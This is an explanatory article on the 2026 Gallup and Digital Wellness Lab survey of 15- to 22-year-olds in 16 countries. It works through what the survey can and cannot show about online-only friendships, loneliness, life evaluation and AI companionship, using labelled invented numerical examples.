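# Online-only friendships and wellbeing in the 2026 Gallup and Digital Wellness Lab survey of young people

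## What did the survey ask, and whom did it ask?

An online-only friendship is a close friendship between people who know each other only through the internet, such as through a game, a group chat or a fan forum. Researchers who study life online have long asked whether such friendships do for young people what face-to-face friendships do. The 2026 Gallup and Digital Wellness Lab survey added an unusually large set of data on this question.

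On 17 November 2026 Gallup, the American polling company, and the Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, published *Friendship in an Online-Offline World*. The report is based on a survey of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The fieldwork ran from 28 May to 21 August 2026, according to *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from the day after publication. The lab studies how social media, games and AI affect young people's health. It had run smaller surveys before, including two in 2025 that each covered roughly 1,500 to 1,600 teenagers in the United States (Digital Wellness Lab, *2025 Impact Report*).

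### Who answered

News accounts name 11 of the 16 countries. Век's *Исследование* (2026), an article in a Russian online newspaper, lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan, Poland, Italy and Spain. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) adds Canada, Brazil and Australia. All of these except Brazil are rich countries, so judging by this list, the results are a poor guide to young people in the world's poorer half.

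The survey also covered a narrow age range, stopping at 22. The World Happiness Report (2026), an annual study of how people around the world rate their lives, counts everyone born in or after 1997 as Generation Z, so the oldest members turned 29 in 2026. The survey left out those aged 23 to 29, so its data can't support a headline about the friendships of "Gen Z" as a whole.

The survey included 15,925 people in 16 countries, an average of about 995 per country. A random sample of that size estimates a national percentage to within about three points either way. About 4% of the young people have close digital ties but no in-person friend. In a country with a sample of average size, that would be about 40 people, too few to estimate a percentage within the group to better than around 15 points either way. The group has perhaps 640 people across all 16 countries, which is enough to describe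 it as a whole but far too few to compare it country by country.

Those margins also assume random selection, which most of the survey did not use. FingerLakes1.com's *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), a staff report on a local news site, gives the fullest account of the recruitment: nonprobability online samples in 14 countries and probability-based, face-to-face samples in the other two. (When Gault writes of online surveys of more than 16,000 people, that is a simplification on both counts.)

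In a probability sample, researchers choose people at random, and everyone in the population has a known chance of being chosen. A nonprobability online sample typically comes from people who signed up to answer questionnaires, often for small rewards, or who clicked on an invitation. Pollsters commonly set quotas for age, sex and region, or weight some answers more heavily, so that the sample resembles the population on those traits.

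Weighting of this kind can't bring in people who are hardly ever online. It also can't correct for traits it leaves out, such as time spent online. People who fill in web questionnaires probably spend more time online than others of the same age and sex, and so have had more chances to make friends there. If so, the survey's figure for online-only friends (37% in the median country) is somewhat too high, but the size of the error is unknown. Comparisons within the sample, such as between the loneliness of those with an online-only friend and those without, should be less affected, but they would still be misleading if lonely people with online friends were especially likely or unlikely to join a panel.

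How a survey is conducted can also affect the answers. A 16-year-old alone with a screen may admit to loneliness that they would play down in front of an interviewer. The economist David Blanchflower and co-authors have found that internet surveys and interviewer surveys produce different results on youth wellbeing. Gallup's better-known annual world survey, the main source for the World Happiness Report, uses a mix of in-person and phone interviews, as Hautau reported for CNN. If young people rate their lives differently in that survey and the 2026 one, the difference in method alone could explain the gap.

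The mixture of methods is less of a problem within the 2026 survey. Two unusual countries out of 16 can shift a median only a little. And when the analysts accounted for country, they were in effect comparing young people with others in the same country, who had answered by the same method.

### What the questions covered

The survey sorted close friendships into three kinds. In Век's paraphrase they are:

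- friendships with face-to-face meetings (the friend is an **in-person friend**);
- friendships that began in person and continued mostly online (**mixed friendships**);
- friendships that exist only on the internet (the friend is an **online-only friend**).

The labels describe friendships, not people, so one young person can have all three kinds at once. Most who have an online-only friend also have an in-person friend. The survey's median figures are 93% for having an in-person friend and 37% for having an online-only friend. In a country with those figures, at least 30% must have both, because the two shares add up to 130%. The similar phrases "having an online-only friend" and "having only online friends" therefore describe very different groups.

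If two people meet in a game and later start seeing each other in town, their friendship would most naturally count as in-person under the definitions above. If respondents treated it that way, the online-only category excludes some of the most successful friendships that began online and includes many that stayed online because of distance or a lack of interest. Because the category reflects where a friendship takes place now, it is a weaker guide to what comes of making friends online.

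The young people also rated the quality of each kind of friendship, meaning how close and supportive it is. The results are grouped into low, medium and high quality. These ratings reflect only the respondents' experience, and their friends might have rated the same friendships differently.

Life evaluation is a person's rating of their own life as a whole, on a ten-point scale. Век's *Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (2026), a second article in the same newspaper, includes a result that helps show how large a point is. It compares young people who had comfortable household finances, always felt safe at home and got on well with a parent or other main caregiver with those whose situation was the opposite on all three. The first group rated their lives 3.4 points higher on average, after allowing for other differences between the groups. That is about the widest gap in the survey, so a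 half-point difference associated with a friendship would matter, but much less than home life.

The news accounts give the share of young people with pronounced loneliness, or say that one group felt lonely more often than another, but they don't give the wording of the question or the cut-off for counting someone as lonely. The percentages can still be used to compare groups within the survey, since the same cut-off applies to everyone. They should not be compared with loneliness rates from elsewhere, because moving the cut-off by one answer category can change such a rate a great deal.

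The survey measured symptoms of anxiety and depression with a screening questionnaire, which does not diagnose either condition. The researchers measured digital attachment by combining time on the person's most-used platform, night-time use in bed, and how often the person felt lost without a phone. The survey also asked about particular online activities (short videos, long videos, buying and selling, posting, and searching for information), what young people do when they feel lonely, and life offline (group activities, a trusted adult outside the family, and safety when walking alone after dark).

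The survey also asked about AI companionship, which the researchers treated separately from the three kinds of human friendship. A third of respondents had used AI for company. Young people also rated the quality of AI companionship, but Gault quotes the researchers' warning against comparing those ratings directly with the ratings for friends, since people may expect different things from a chatbot than from a person.

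### Country medians

Most of the headline percentages are country medians. The analysts calculate a percentage for each of the 16 countries, put the results in order and take the point halfway between the eighth and the ninth. A median of 93% with an in-person friend means that the share was about 93% or higher in half the countries and about 93% or lower in the other half. Every country counts equally, whatever its population, so the median is not the share of all 15,925 respondents or of all young people in the 16 countries combined.

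Median percentages across countries need not add up to 100%, even when the percentages within each country do. Here is an invented example with three countries and three levels of friendship quality.

| | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Country B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Country C | 50% | 20% | 30% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 40% | 30% | 90% |

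The medians total 90% even though no respondents are missing, because each comes from a different country (the low figure from B, the medium from A and the high from C).

Subtraction is safe only for a plain yes-or-no question. If the median share with an in-person friend is 93%, the median share without one is exactly 7%. Subtracting the 4% who have close digital ties but no in-person friend leaves 3% with no close friend of any kind. That figure may be close, but it isn't guaranteed to be exact because the 7% and 4% are both medians.

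### Odds and odds ratios

Some findings about friendship and wellbeing take the form of odds. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

If 20% of a group are lonely, the odds of loneliness in that group are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or one lonely person for every four who are not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups.

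Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of young people without some trait are lonely, and that the odds ratio for those with the trait is 1.5. The odds of being lonely are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 for the first group and 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 for the second. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, so about 27% of the second group are lonely (0.375 / 1.375 ≈ 0.27). Reading "1.5 times the odds" as "1.5 times as many" would wrongly give 30%.

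The odds ratio and the ratio of percentages differ more as the outcome becomes more common. According to Век, the survey found pronounced loneliness in 20% of young people with low digital attachment and 42% of those with very high attachment. The second percentage is 2.1 times the first. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.72, giving an odds ratio of 2.9, which is also correct but sounds much worse.

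According to Век's article on family and the digital environment, young people with a good in-person friendship had about twice the *шансы* of being in the group with the highest wellbeing, compared with those who had no such friendship. The Russian word can mean either odds in the statistical sense or chances in the everyday sense. It probably means odds here, since the article is reporting a statistical analysis, and in that case the difference is smaller than a doubling of the probability. For example, if 40% of the young people without such a friendship were in the top group (an invented figure), doubling the odds would put the share among those with one at 57%, not 80%.

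Analysts accept odds ratios because the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes produces them and can account for other differences between people. One analysis that Gault quotes, of young people with none of the three kinds of friendship, accounted for country, gender, age, how urban the person's surroundings are, and the quality of the relationship with a parent or caregiver. "Accounting for" these factors means, roughly, that the model compares people who are alike in them. The model cannot account for anything the survey did not measure. Because each person answered only once, an odds ratio here shows an association but does not establish what causes what.

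### Pinterest's part

Gallup titled the report's launch page *Boston Children's Hospital - Pinterest Report Launch*, referring to the company whose site lets people search for and save images. According to FingerLakes1.com, the Pinterest Impact Fund supported the study.

Pinterest and the lab had worked together before the survey. Pinterest's *The Inspired Internet Pledge* (2023) announced the company's support for a set of commitments to a safer internet, which the lab had created with Pinterest. The company also helped sponsor a youth summit that the lab co-hosted in 2025. In *The wellbeing edit* (2026), a press release from the September before the survey came out, Pinterest said that 65% of its 2026 strategic philanthropy was going to youth mental health and emotional wellbeing.

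The funding disclosure in the Digital Wellness Lab's *Advancing Knowledge for a Healthier Digital Future* describes its supporters' money as unrestricted and bars them from the design, analysis or reporting of research. The lab's *Supporters* page adds that it does no research for hire. Both statements cover the lab's work in general, and the disclosure is older than this survey, so neither shows what terms Pinterest and the two research partners agreed on for the survey.

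Pinterest has a stake in the subject. Its September release presents the site as a place that sends teenagers back offline, in contrast to social media built to hold their attention. The survey's findings suit that message, since in-person friendships come out ahead and scrolling through short videos is associated with lower life evaluations. The findings are less favorable to TikTok, which the lab also lists as a supporter. None of these documents describes either company as involved in the questions or the analysis.

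## How many young people have online-only friends, and who are they?

Век reports that a median of 93% of young people have an in-person friend and a median of 37% have an online-only friend. Only 4% have close digital ties but no in-person friend. "Digital ties" probably includes mixed friendships as well as online-only ones, so the 4% could include both someone who knows all their close friends from a game and someone who has left home for university and keeps up with old school friends by phone.

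Press accounts of the survey don't give a separate figure for mixed friendships. At least 37% of young people must have a close digital tie of either kind, and the share is probably much higher, since friends often move away or change schools.

### The overlap, for 100 young people

If all of these medians held in one country, 7 of every 100 young people there would have no in-person friend. Four of those seven would have close digital ties, and the other three would have no close friend of any kind.

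Of the 100 young people, 37 have an online-only friend. Only four of the 100 have digital ties but no in-person friend, so at least 33 of the 37 also have an in-person friend.

| Situation | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| An in-person friend and an online-only friend | 33 to 37 |
| An in-person friend but no online-only friend | 56 to 60 |
| Close digital ties but no in-person friend | 4 |
| No close friend of any kind | 3 |

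The ranges depend on the four people's digital ties. The first two rows are 33 and 60 if all four have an online-only friend, and 37 and 56 if all four have only mixed friendships. Either way, at least about nine in ten young people with an online-only friend also have a close friend they meet face to face.

These numbers are approximate because they combine medians, but the main conclusion would hold even if the errors were large. In a country where 37% of young people have an online-only friend, most of that 37% could lack an in-person friend only if at least 19% of all young people there lacked one, and the median share who lack one is 7%.

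People with no in-person friend may be more likely than others to have an online-only friend, but the figures don't establish this. If all four people with digital ties alone have an online-only friend, then 57% of those with no in-person friend have one (4 of 7), compared with 35% of everyone else (33 of 93). If only two of the four do, the comparison reverses, to 29% (2 of 7) against 38% (35 of 93).

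The ratings of online-only friendships that Век reports almost certainly come from the 37%, because the survey asked about the quality of each kind of friendship. Век refers to these respondents with a Russian phrase that literally means "those who have only an online friend", which would describe some of the 4%. That reading would cut the number of respondents from perhaps 5,900 to about 640 or fewer.

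Both Век and Gault report that online friendships tend to add to in-person ones rather than replace them. The overlap supports this in that most young people with an online-only friend also have an in-person one, but it doesn't show how much time they spend on each. A teenager who used to see a close friend every day but now sees them once a month because of an online group would still count among the 93%.

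### Wanting more time in person

According to Век, 68% of young people with close online friends would like to spend more time with friends in person. If the same percentage applies to those with an online-only friend, that is about 25 of the 37. At most four of those 25 lack a close in-person friend, so at least 21 have one and still want more time with friends in person.

The 68% is hard to interpret without the matching figure for young people who have no close online friends. School, work, money and transport limit how often anyone sees their friends, so perhaps two-thirds of that group would give the same answer. If so, the wish would have little to do with online friendship.

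The wording also doesn't make clear which friends the young people want to see. If they want to meet their online friends, distance probably keeps many of these friendships online. If they want to see more of the friends they already meet, online friends may not fully satisfy their need for company.

### Differences between groups

The press accounts don't break down online-only friendship by country, age, gender or place of residence. The median of 37% also doesn't show how much countries differ, because they could all be close to 37% or range from 15% to 60%. The project's next stage, a more detailed study of young people's experiences, may provide more detail about who has online-only friends. Век reports that the results are due in early 2027.

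*Younger and LGBTQ Adults in the U.S. Stand Out for Finding Friendship* (McClain, 2026), a separate report from the Pew Research Center, finds that roughly a quarter of Americans have friends they met online. Younger adults and LGBTQ adults are especially likely to have made friends this way, and most people with such friends have since met them in person.

Pew's one-quarter figure and the 37% measure different things. Pew counted friends by where people first met them, so friends who met online and now see each other regularly in person are included in Pew's figure but probably not in the 37%.

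The share of 15- to 22-year-olds who have ever made a close friend online is probably higher than 37%, because most Americans with friends from the internet have met them in person. Pew's lower figure is consistent with this, since it covers adults of all ages and younger adults are more likely to have such friends.

### Young people with no close friends

About 3 of the 100 young people have no in-person, mixed or online-only friends, which would be roughly 480 people in the full sample. The researchers found several characteristics that were more common in this group. Gault quotes them as singling out the lack of a trusted adult outside the family, such as a teacher, coach or neighbour.

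The link remained substantial after the researchers accounted for basic traits, such as age and country, and for the quality of the relationship with a parent or caregiver. Among young people who got on about equally well with their caregivers, those without a trusted adult were still more likely to have no close friends. The caregiver adjustment matters because a difficult home life could make it hard for some young people to trust anyone, leaving them with neither friends nor a trusted adult.

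Several other explanations remain:

- Sports teams, clubs and religious communities introduce young people to friends and to adults at the same time. The survey linked weekly in-person group activities to higher wellbeing, as *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* reports, but the researchers' adjustment here didn't include these activities.
- A very shy or anxious person may find it hard to get close to people of any age.
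- The influence may run from friends to adults, since a close friend's mother or father can become a trusted adult.

The researchers compared young people who had no close friends with others. Gault reverses this by introducing the finding as an analysis of young people who have no trusted adults. Most young people without a trusted adult probably do have close friends. If 20% of all young people had no trusted adult outside the family (an invented figure), the 3% with no close friends could make up at most 15% of that 20%.

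The fairest way to test whether digital friendships are better than nothing is to compare the 4% who have close digital ties but no in-person friend with the people who have no close friends, since neither group has a close friend to meet face to face. With about 480 people in one group and 640 in the other, the survey could at best detect a difference in loneliness of around six percentage points, so it could miss a smaller benefit or harm.

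### AI companionship

Gault reports that young people with online-only friends were more likely than others to use AI for companionship. Across all respondents, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% for advice and 33% for companionship. The 33% may include people who chatted with an AI system a few times because they were bored, although Gault opens by describing the group as having "an AI companion", which suggests a lasting attachment to one chatbot.

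The researchers caution that the pattern doesn't establish whether AI companionship "supplements or substitutes for human relationships". The prevalence figures do imply that most young people who use AI for company also have a close friend they meet in person. If 33 of every 100 young people use AI for company and only seven have no such friend, at least 26 of the 33, or about four in five, have one. AI could still take up time they would otherwise spend with that friend.

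Differences between countries may explain part of the link between AI use and online-only friends. About 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom use AI for any purpose at least once a day, compared with around 35% in Japan and Italy and almost 40% in Brazil. If online-only friends are also more common in the countries where young people use AI most, the two would be correlated in the combined data even if unrelated within each country. Gault doesn't mention whether the researchers accounted for country in this comparison.

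Young people's opinions of AI companionship vary even more. Almost half of the Australians who used AI for company rated it as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. If about a third of each national sample answered this question, or around 330 people per country, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Some of it may still exist because people in some countries give top ratings more freely than people in others. In most countries, a medium rating was more common than either a high or a low one.

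Young people who used AI for company also reported more loneliness. The researchers acknowledge that loneliness may lead young people to AI, that AI may affect their social lives, or that other circumstances may explain both the AI use and the loneliness.

An experiment can separate these possibilities, and one has done so for general AI use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile) and saw people in person more often. Because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, the result suggests that even practical AI use can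 displace some human contact, but it is only indirect evidence about AI companionship.

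## Are young people with online-only friends lonelier than others?

Young people with online-only friends may be lonelier than others, but the published evidence is indirect. The closest finding compares young people by whom they often talk to rather than by whether they have online-only friends. Gault quotes the researchers as saying that young people who often communicate online with strangers or online-only friends are more likely to report higher loneliness than those who often communicate with in-person friends or family.

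News coverage of the survey gives only the direction of this difference, without percentages or an odds ratio, and mentions no adjustment for other traits. It also doesn't compare loneliness between the 37% who have an online-only friend and the 63% who don't.

### Whom young people talk to

Frequent contact with strangers or online-only friends is different from having an online-only friend. A teenager might chat with strangers in a game every evening without being friends with any of them. Another might have an online-only friend but message them only once a month, which probably wouldn't count as frequent contact.

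If the researchers put strangers and online-only friends in a single category, the strangers could account for the whole difference. Suppose 35% of those who mostly talk to strangers are lonely, compared with 25% of those who mostly talk to online-only friends and 25% of those who talk to in-person friends or family. If the category contains equal numbers of the first two groups, its overall rate is 30%, which is higher than the comparison group's even though the people talking to online-only friends are no lonelier than that group. But the researchers' sentence may instead summarize separate results for strangers and online-only friends, in which case the finding does apply to online-only friends.

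It's also unclear whether "communicate" with in-person friends or family means seeing them or messaging them. If it means messaging, both groups are in frequent contact with people online, and the difference in loneliness depends on who those people are. The finding would then be weak support for simply keeping young people off their phones.

The two groups probably overlap a lot, since many young people message a school friend and an online-only friend on the same day. Those who do are counted in both groups, which tends to bring the two loneliness rates closer together. The difference in loneliness between young people who message just school friends and those who message just online-only friends could therefore be larger than the reported difference.

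Some of the difference in loneliness may also come from home life rather than friendships. Young people who often talk to their family are probably more likely to have a good relationship with a parent or caregiver, which is one of the survey's strongest correlates of life evaluation.

Contact with an online-only friend could also help a lonely person in the moment without making them less lonely overall. Six in ten young people often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely. According to Gault, those who scroll find it about as helpful as others find spending time with people in person. Scrolling isn't the same as talking to an online-only friend, so this is only weak evidence that talking to one would help.

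### In-person, mixed and no close friends

Gault and Век both report that young people with strong in-person friendships feel lonely less often. This finding is about the quality of those friendships, so it doesn't show how much lonelier young people are when they have no in-person friends. The coverage doesn't give separate loneliness rates for young people with mixed friendships, several kinds of friend at once, or no close friend.

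Because 93% of young people have an in-person friend, the loneliness rate for that group must be close to the rate for all young people. For example, if 25% of all young people were lonely, and the rate was 60% among the 7% without an in-person friend, then out of every 100 young people, about 4 would be lonely and have no in-person friend, and about 21 would be lonely and have one. The loneliness rate for those with an in-person friend would be about 22% (21 of 93), only three points below the overall rate.

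Many young people in the survey are lonely despite having a close friend they meet in person. Pronounced loneliness affected 20% of those with low digital attachment, and loneliness rose with attachment, so the overall rate was probably at least 20%. Only seven in 100 young people lack a close in-person friend, so if 20 in 100 are lonely, at least 13 of those 20, or about two-thirds, have one.

By the same reasoning, at most four of the 20 lonely young people, and probably fewer, have close digital ties but no in-person friend. Although these limits are approximate, most lonely young people don't fit the familiar picture of a teenager whose only friends are on a screen.

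### How the comparison group changes the answer

A group's loneliness rate depends on who is in the group. In an invented example, 37 of 100 young people have an online-only friend, and four of those 37 have no in-person friend. In this example, 60% of people without an in-person friend are lonely, compared with 25% of people who have one, and having an online-only friend makes no difference to anyone's loneliness.

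| Close friends | Number of people | Number lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person and online-only | 33 | 8.25 | 25% |
| Online-only but not in-person | 4 | 2.4 | 60% |
| **Everyone with an online-only friend** | **37** | **10.65** | **29%** |
| In-person but not online-only | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| No close friend of any kind | 3 | 1.8 | 60% |
| **Everyone without an online-only friend** | **63** | **16.8** | **27%** |

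The 37 young people with an online-only friend have a loneliness rate of about 29%, four percentage points above the general rate, because four of them have no in-person friend. The other 33 have the same loneliness rate as young people who have an in-person friend but no online-only friend.

The same 100 people can produce very different results, depending on which groups an analyst compares:

| Comparison | Shares lonely | Odds ratio |
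|---|---|---|
| Online-only but no in-person friend, against everyone with an in-person friend | 60% and 25% | 4.5 |
| Any online-only friend, against an in-person friend but no online-only friend | 29% and 25% | 1.2 |
| Any online-only friend, against no online-only friend | 29% and 27% | 1.1 |
| Both kinds of friend, against an in-person friend but no online-only friend | 25% and 25% | 1.0 |
| Online-only but no in-person friend, against no close friend of any kind | 60% and 60% | 1.0 |

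A headline based on the top row, such as "Teenagers with only online friends are more than twice as likely to be lonely", would be true of the four people it describes. It would badly mislead readers who applied it to all 37, because the other 33 have the same loneliness rate as other young people with an in-person friend.

A large sample doesn't remove this problem. In a survey of 15,925 people, about 5,900 would have an online-only friend and about 10,000 would not. With random sampling, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 1.5 percentage points. Even the two-point gap in the third row would be statistically significant, meaning chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. An analyst could correctly report that young people with an online-only friend were significantly lonelier, even though having that friend made no difference to their loneliness.

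The direction of the gap also depends on how many of the four people with close digital ties but no in-person friend have an online-only friend, a number that is missing from the coverage. The example assumes that all four do. If two of them have only mixed friendships, the 37 include two people without an in-person friend and 35 who have one. Their loneliness rate falls to 26.9%, while the rate for the other 63 rises to 27.8%. The young people with an online-only friend are then slightly less lonely than the rest, although no one's loneliness has changed.

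This kind of comparison can also hide a benefit. If, in the original example, an online-only friend lowered the loneliness rate from 60% to 45% for people who have no in-person friend, that would be a large benefit for them. But it would reach only four of the 37 people with an online-only friend. The 37 would still have a loneliness rate of 27.2%, compared with 26.7% for the 63 without an online-only friend.

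A lack of in-person friends can explain only a limited increase in loneliness. Even if all four people without in-person friends were lonely and the rate for the other 33 stayed at 25%, the rate for the 37 would be only 33%. If the full data showed that 40% of young people with an online-only friend were lonely, something else would have to account for much of the gap.

The finding about contact may have a similar explanation. Young people who often talk online to strangers or online-only friends probably include more who rarely see anyone else. If those people are much lonelier than average, they could raise the whole group's loneliness rate, even if online contact makes no difference to the majority who also see friends and family.

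### Money, phone habits and country

The 25% in the example is invented but realistic. Roser's *Many people feel lonely, especially in poorer countries*, an article on the statistics site Our World in Data, reports that 23% of people aged 15 and over felt lonely during a lot of the previous day. The figure comes from the 2025 Gallup World Poll, which asked around 1,000 people in each of about 140 countries. Because the poll included older people and asked about a single day, it doesn't show whether the young people in the 2026 survey are unusually lonely.

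Roser also reports that, within countries, 32% of people who find it difficult to get by on their income feel lonely, compared with 15% of those who live comfortably. Going out with friends often costs money, so young people from poorer homes might rely more on friends online.

Still, differences in family finances alone would probably create only a small gap. Suppose that 30% of young people with an online-only friend come from homes that struggle financially, compared with 20% of other young people. If everyone else lives comfortably and Roser's rates apply, about 20% of the first group and 18% of the second would be lonely. The gap is less than two points, even though young people from struggling homes are twice as likely to be lonely, because the share who come from such homes differs only moderately between the groups.

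Digital attachment could have a larger effect. Someone whose close friend is online probably spends more time on a favorite platform and more nights on a phone in bed, and both count toward the researchers' measure of attachment. Suppose 30% of young people with an online-only friend had very high attachment (42% lonely), compared with 15% of others, and the rest of both groups had low attachment (20% lonely). Then about 27% of those with an online-only friend would be lonely, compared with about 23% of others.

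It's not obvious that an analyst should remove this difference. If young people stay up late because they are talking to an online-only friend, the friendship is partly causing the late nights. Accounting for digital attachment would then remove some of the friendship's effect on loneliness.

As with AI companionship, differences between countries can also create a loneliness gap between people with and without online-only friends when analysts combine all the respondents. In the World Poll, loneliness averages 28% in countries with annual economic output per person below $5,000 and 16% in those above $40,000. The 2026 survey mostly covers rich countries, so its national rates may vary less. The problem can still be seen in an invented example with two countries. Each has 1,000 respondents, and within each country people with and without an online-only friend are equally lonely.

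| | Share with an online-only friend | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 15% |
| Country B | 50% | 30% |
| Both countries, people with an online-only friend | | 26% |
| Both countries, people without one | | 21% |

The combined data show a five-point gap that doesn't exist in either country. It appears because most of the people with an online-only friend live in the lonelier country. Analysts can avoid this by calculating the gap in each country and then taking the median of the gaps, which is zero in this example.

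### Accounting for other friendships

The most informative comparison would be between young people with the same kinds of other friends who differ only in whether they have an online-only friend. In the 100-person example, that means comparing the 33 with the 60 and the four with the three.

According to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate*, the researchers accounted for the other types of friendship when they analyzed life evaluation. They found that an online-only friendship was not associated with an improvement comparable to that for a medium- or high-quality in-person friendship. That could mean a smaller improvement or none.

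This result is weak evidence against a large loneliness gap. Lonely people tend to rate their lives lower, so if young people with an online-only friend were much lonelier than others with similar friendships, they would probably rate their lives lower too. The article reports no such drop. But a modest difference in loneliness might barely affect how people rate their lives.

The adjusted result also mostly describes young people who have an in-person friend, since they make up 93 of the 100. An online-only friend could matter a great deal to the seven who have no in-person friend without changing the overall result much.

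## Does a closer online-only friendship go with better wellbeing?

The survey found little or no sign that young people with a closer online-only friendship are less lonely. By contrast, young people who rate their in-person friendships more highly are less lonely and more satisfied with their lives. News accounts differ somewhat on whether the quality of an online-only friendship is related to how young people rate their lives.

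### How young people rated their friendships

According to Век, 26% of young people with an online-only friend rated that friendship high in quality, compared with 41% for in-person friendships. The coverage doesn't list the questions behind the rating, explain the cut-offs between low, medium and high, or give a quality figure for mixed friendships.

Of 100 young people, 37 have an online-only friend, and about 10 have a high-quality online-only friendship. Almost four times as many, about 38, have a high-quality in-person friendship (41% of the 93 who have an in-person friend). The gap is mainly because far more young people have an in-person friend than an online-only one.

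The ratings also show that many in-person friendships are not especially close. Gault writes that around 93% of young people have at least one "strong" in-person friendship, but 93% is the share with any close in-person friend. More than half of young people did not rate that friendship highly.

The gap between 41% and 26% may partly reflect how many friends people have, because someone with several in-person friends might think of the best one when answering. If every friendship, online or not, had a 26% chance of being high in quality, someone with two in-person friends would have a 45% chance of having at least one high-quality in-person friendship (1 − 0.74² ≈ 0.45), compared with 26% for someone with one online-only friend. This calculation exaggerates the effect, since a person who rates one friend highly will often rate another highly too, but it shows how a gap could appear even if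 individual in-person friendships were no better.

Some good friendships also stop being online-only when the friends start to meet, as most of the Americans with internet friends in McClain's report have done. For example, if 40 of 100 friendships that began online are high in quality, and half of those and a quarter of the rest move offline, 65 remain online-only, including 20 high-quality ones. The high-quality share of online-only friendships falls from 40% to 31%, even though no friendship has gotten worse.

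A fairer comparison would use only young people who have both kinds of friend, and count how many rate their in-person friendship higher. Each person would rate both friendships, so it would matter less that some people tend to give higher ratings. At least nine in ten of those with an online-only friend also have an in-person friend, so the survey has plenty of data for this comparison, but the coverage doesn't report a result.

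### Better in-person friendships and wellbeing

*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* reports that both medium-quality and high-quality in-person friendships go with higher life evaluations.

According to Век, young people with a good in-person friendship have about twice the odds of being in the highest wellbeing group as those without one. For example, if 30% of those without such a friendship were in the top group, about 46% of those with one would be, rather than 60%.

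These invented figures show how the result changes with the starting point:

| Share in the top group without a good in-person friendship | Share with one, if the odds double | Share with one, if the percentage doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 30% | 46% | 60% |
| 50% | 67% | 100% |

Even 46% against 30% is a considerable gap, but how much of it reflects friendship depends on the comparison group. "No such friendship" could mean having no in-person friend at all, which describes only 7% of young people. They probably differ from others in many ways besides friendship, including family circumstances. If the phrase also covers people with a low-quality in-person friendship, the comparison is more informative about what a better friendship adds.

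The coverage gives no equivalent odds for mixed or online-only friendships, so it is impossible to say how much stronger the link is for in-person friendships. If a good online-only friendship went with 1.2 times the odds, for example, a 30% share would rise to 34%.

### What "no comparable difference" means

Gault quotes the researchers as finding that, for loneliness, "no comparable difference appears across levels of online-only friendship quality". Any difference in loneliness between young people who rated their online-only friendship as high in quality and those who rated theirs as low was much smaller than the difference seen with in-person friendships.

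The sentence describes the pattern for online friendships as much weaker rather than absent, for both loneliness and life evaluation, so there may still be a small difference.

The finding is also based only on comparisons among people who have an online-only friend. If 25% of young people without one are lonely, the rate among those with one could be 20% at every level of friendship quality, or 30% at every level. Both would fit the finding, but young people with online-only friends would be less lonely than those without in the first case and lonelier in the second.

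Two accounts seem to conflict on life evaluation. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* reports that having an online-only friend was not associated with an improvement comparable to that seen with a good in-person friendship. But Gault writes that stronger friendships made people happier "no matter how the connection was made".

Both could be right, because having an online-only friend is different from having a close one. For example, young people without an online-only friend might rate their lives at 6.5 on average, while those with one might average 6.3 if the friendship is low in quality, 6.5 if it is medium and 6.8 if it is high. If a quarter of these friendships are low in quality, half are medium and a quarter are high, the average for everyone with an online-only friend is also about 6.5. The two groups then rate their lives about the same, even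 though people with high-quality friendships rate theirs half a point higher than people with low-quality ones. Taken together, the three accounts most likely mean that closer online-only friendships go with slightly higher life evaluations.

Gault's general statement is also the only published result that seems to cover the quality of mixed friendships. Detailed figures for mixed friendships would help explain the online-only result. If their quality is closely linked to loneliness, the online-only result may be due to the lack of a shared past in person. If the link is as weak as it is for online-only friendships, the lack of regular face-to-face contact is a more likely explanation.

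The weak online-only result makes the in-person result more convincing, because it suggests that low mood alone probably doesn't explain the in-person link. The same people rated their friendships and their own wellbeing, so someone in a low mood might rate both poorly, which could create a link even if friends made no difference. But low mood should also affect ratings of online-only friends, and the link between those ratings and loneliness is much weaker. Mood alone could still explain the in-person link if it distorts people's view of the friends they meet much more than their view of friends online.

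### Why might quality matter less online?

Fewer young people have an online-only friend, so estimates for this group are less certain, but the sample is large enough that this is unlikely to be the main explanation. About 5,900 respondents have an online-only friend, and roughly 1,500 of them rated the friendship high in quality. If a similar number rated it low, random sampling would give a margin of error of about three percentage points for the difference in loneliness between the two groups, compared with about two points for in-person friendships. The actual uncertainty is greater because most of the samples weren't random, but a ten-point difference would still very likely show up in the data.

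Estimates for a single country are much less precise. A typical national sample would have only about 95 people with a high-quality online-only friendship, giving a margin of error of around 12 points. If the researchers looked for a clear difference country by country, they could easily have missed one.

A stronger explanation is that most young people with an online-only friend also have an in-person friend. A closer online friend may not make someone less lonely if they already have good company at school. If the quality of the online friendship affects loneliness only for the four or fewer of the 37 who have no in-person friend, even a 20-point difference among them would produce a gap of only about two points for the whole group.

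The researchers could test this by splitting respondents with an online-only friend by whether they also have an in-person friend. At most about 640 would have no in-person friend, and perhaps 165 of those would have a high-quality online-only friendship. If the low-quality group were about the same size, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be about 11 points. The survey could then detect a 20-point difference in loneliness, but not a five-point one.

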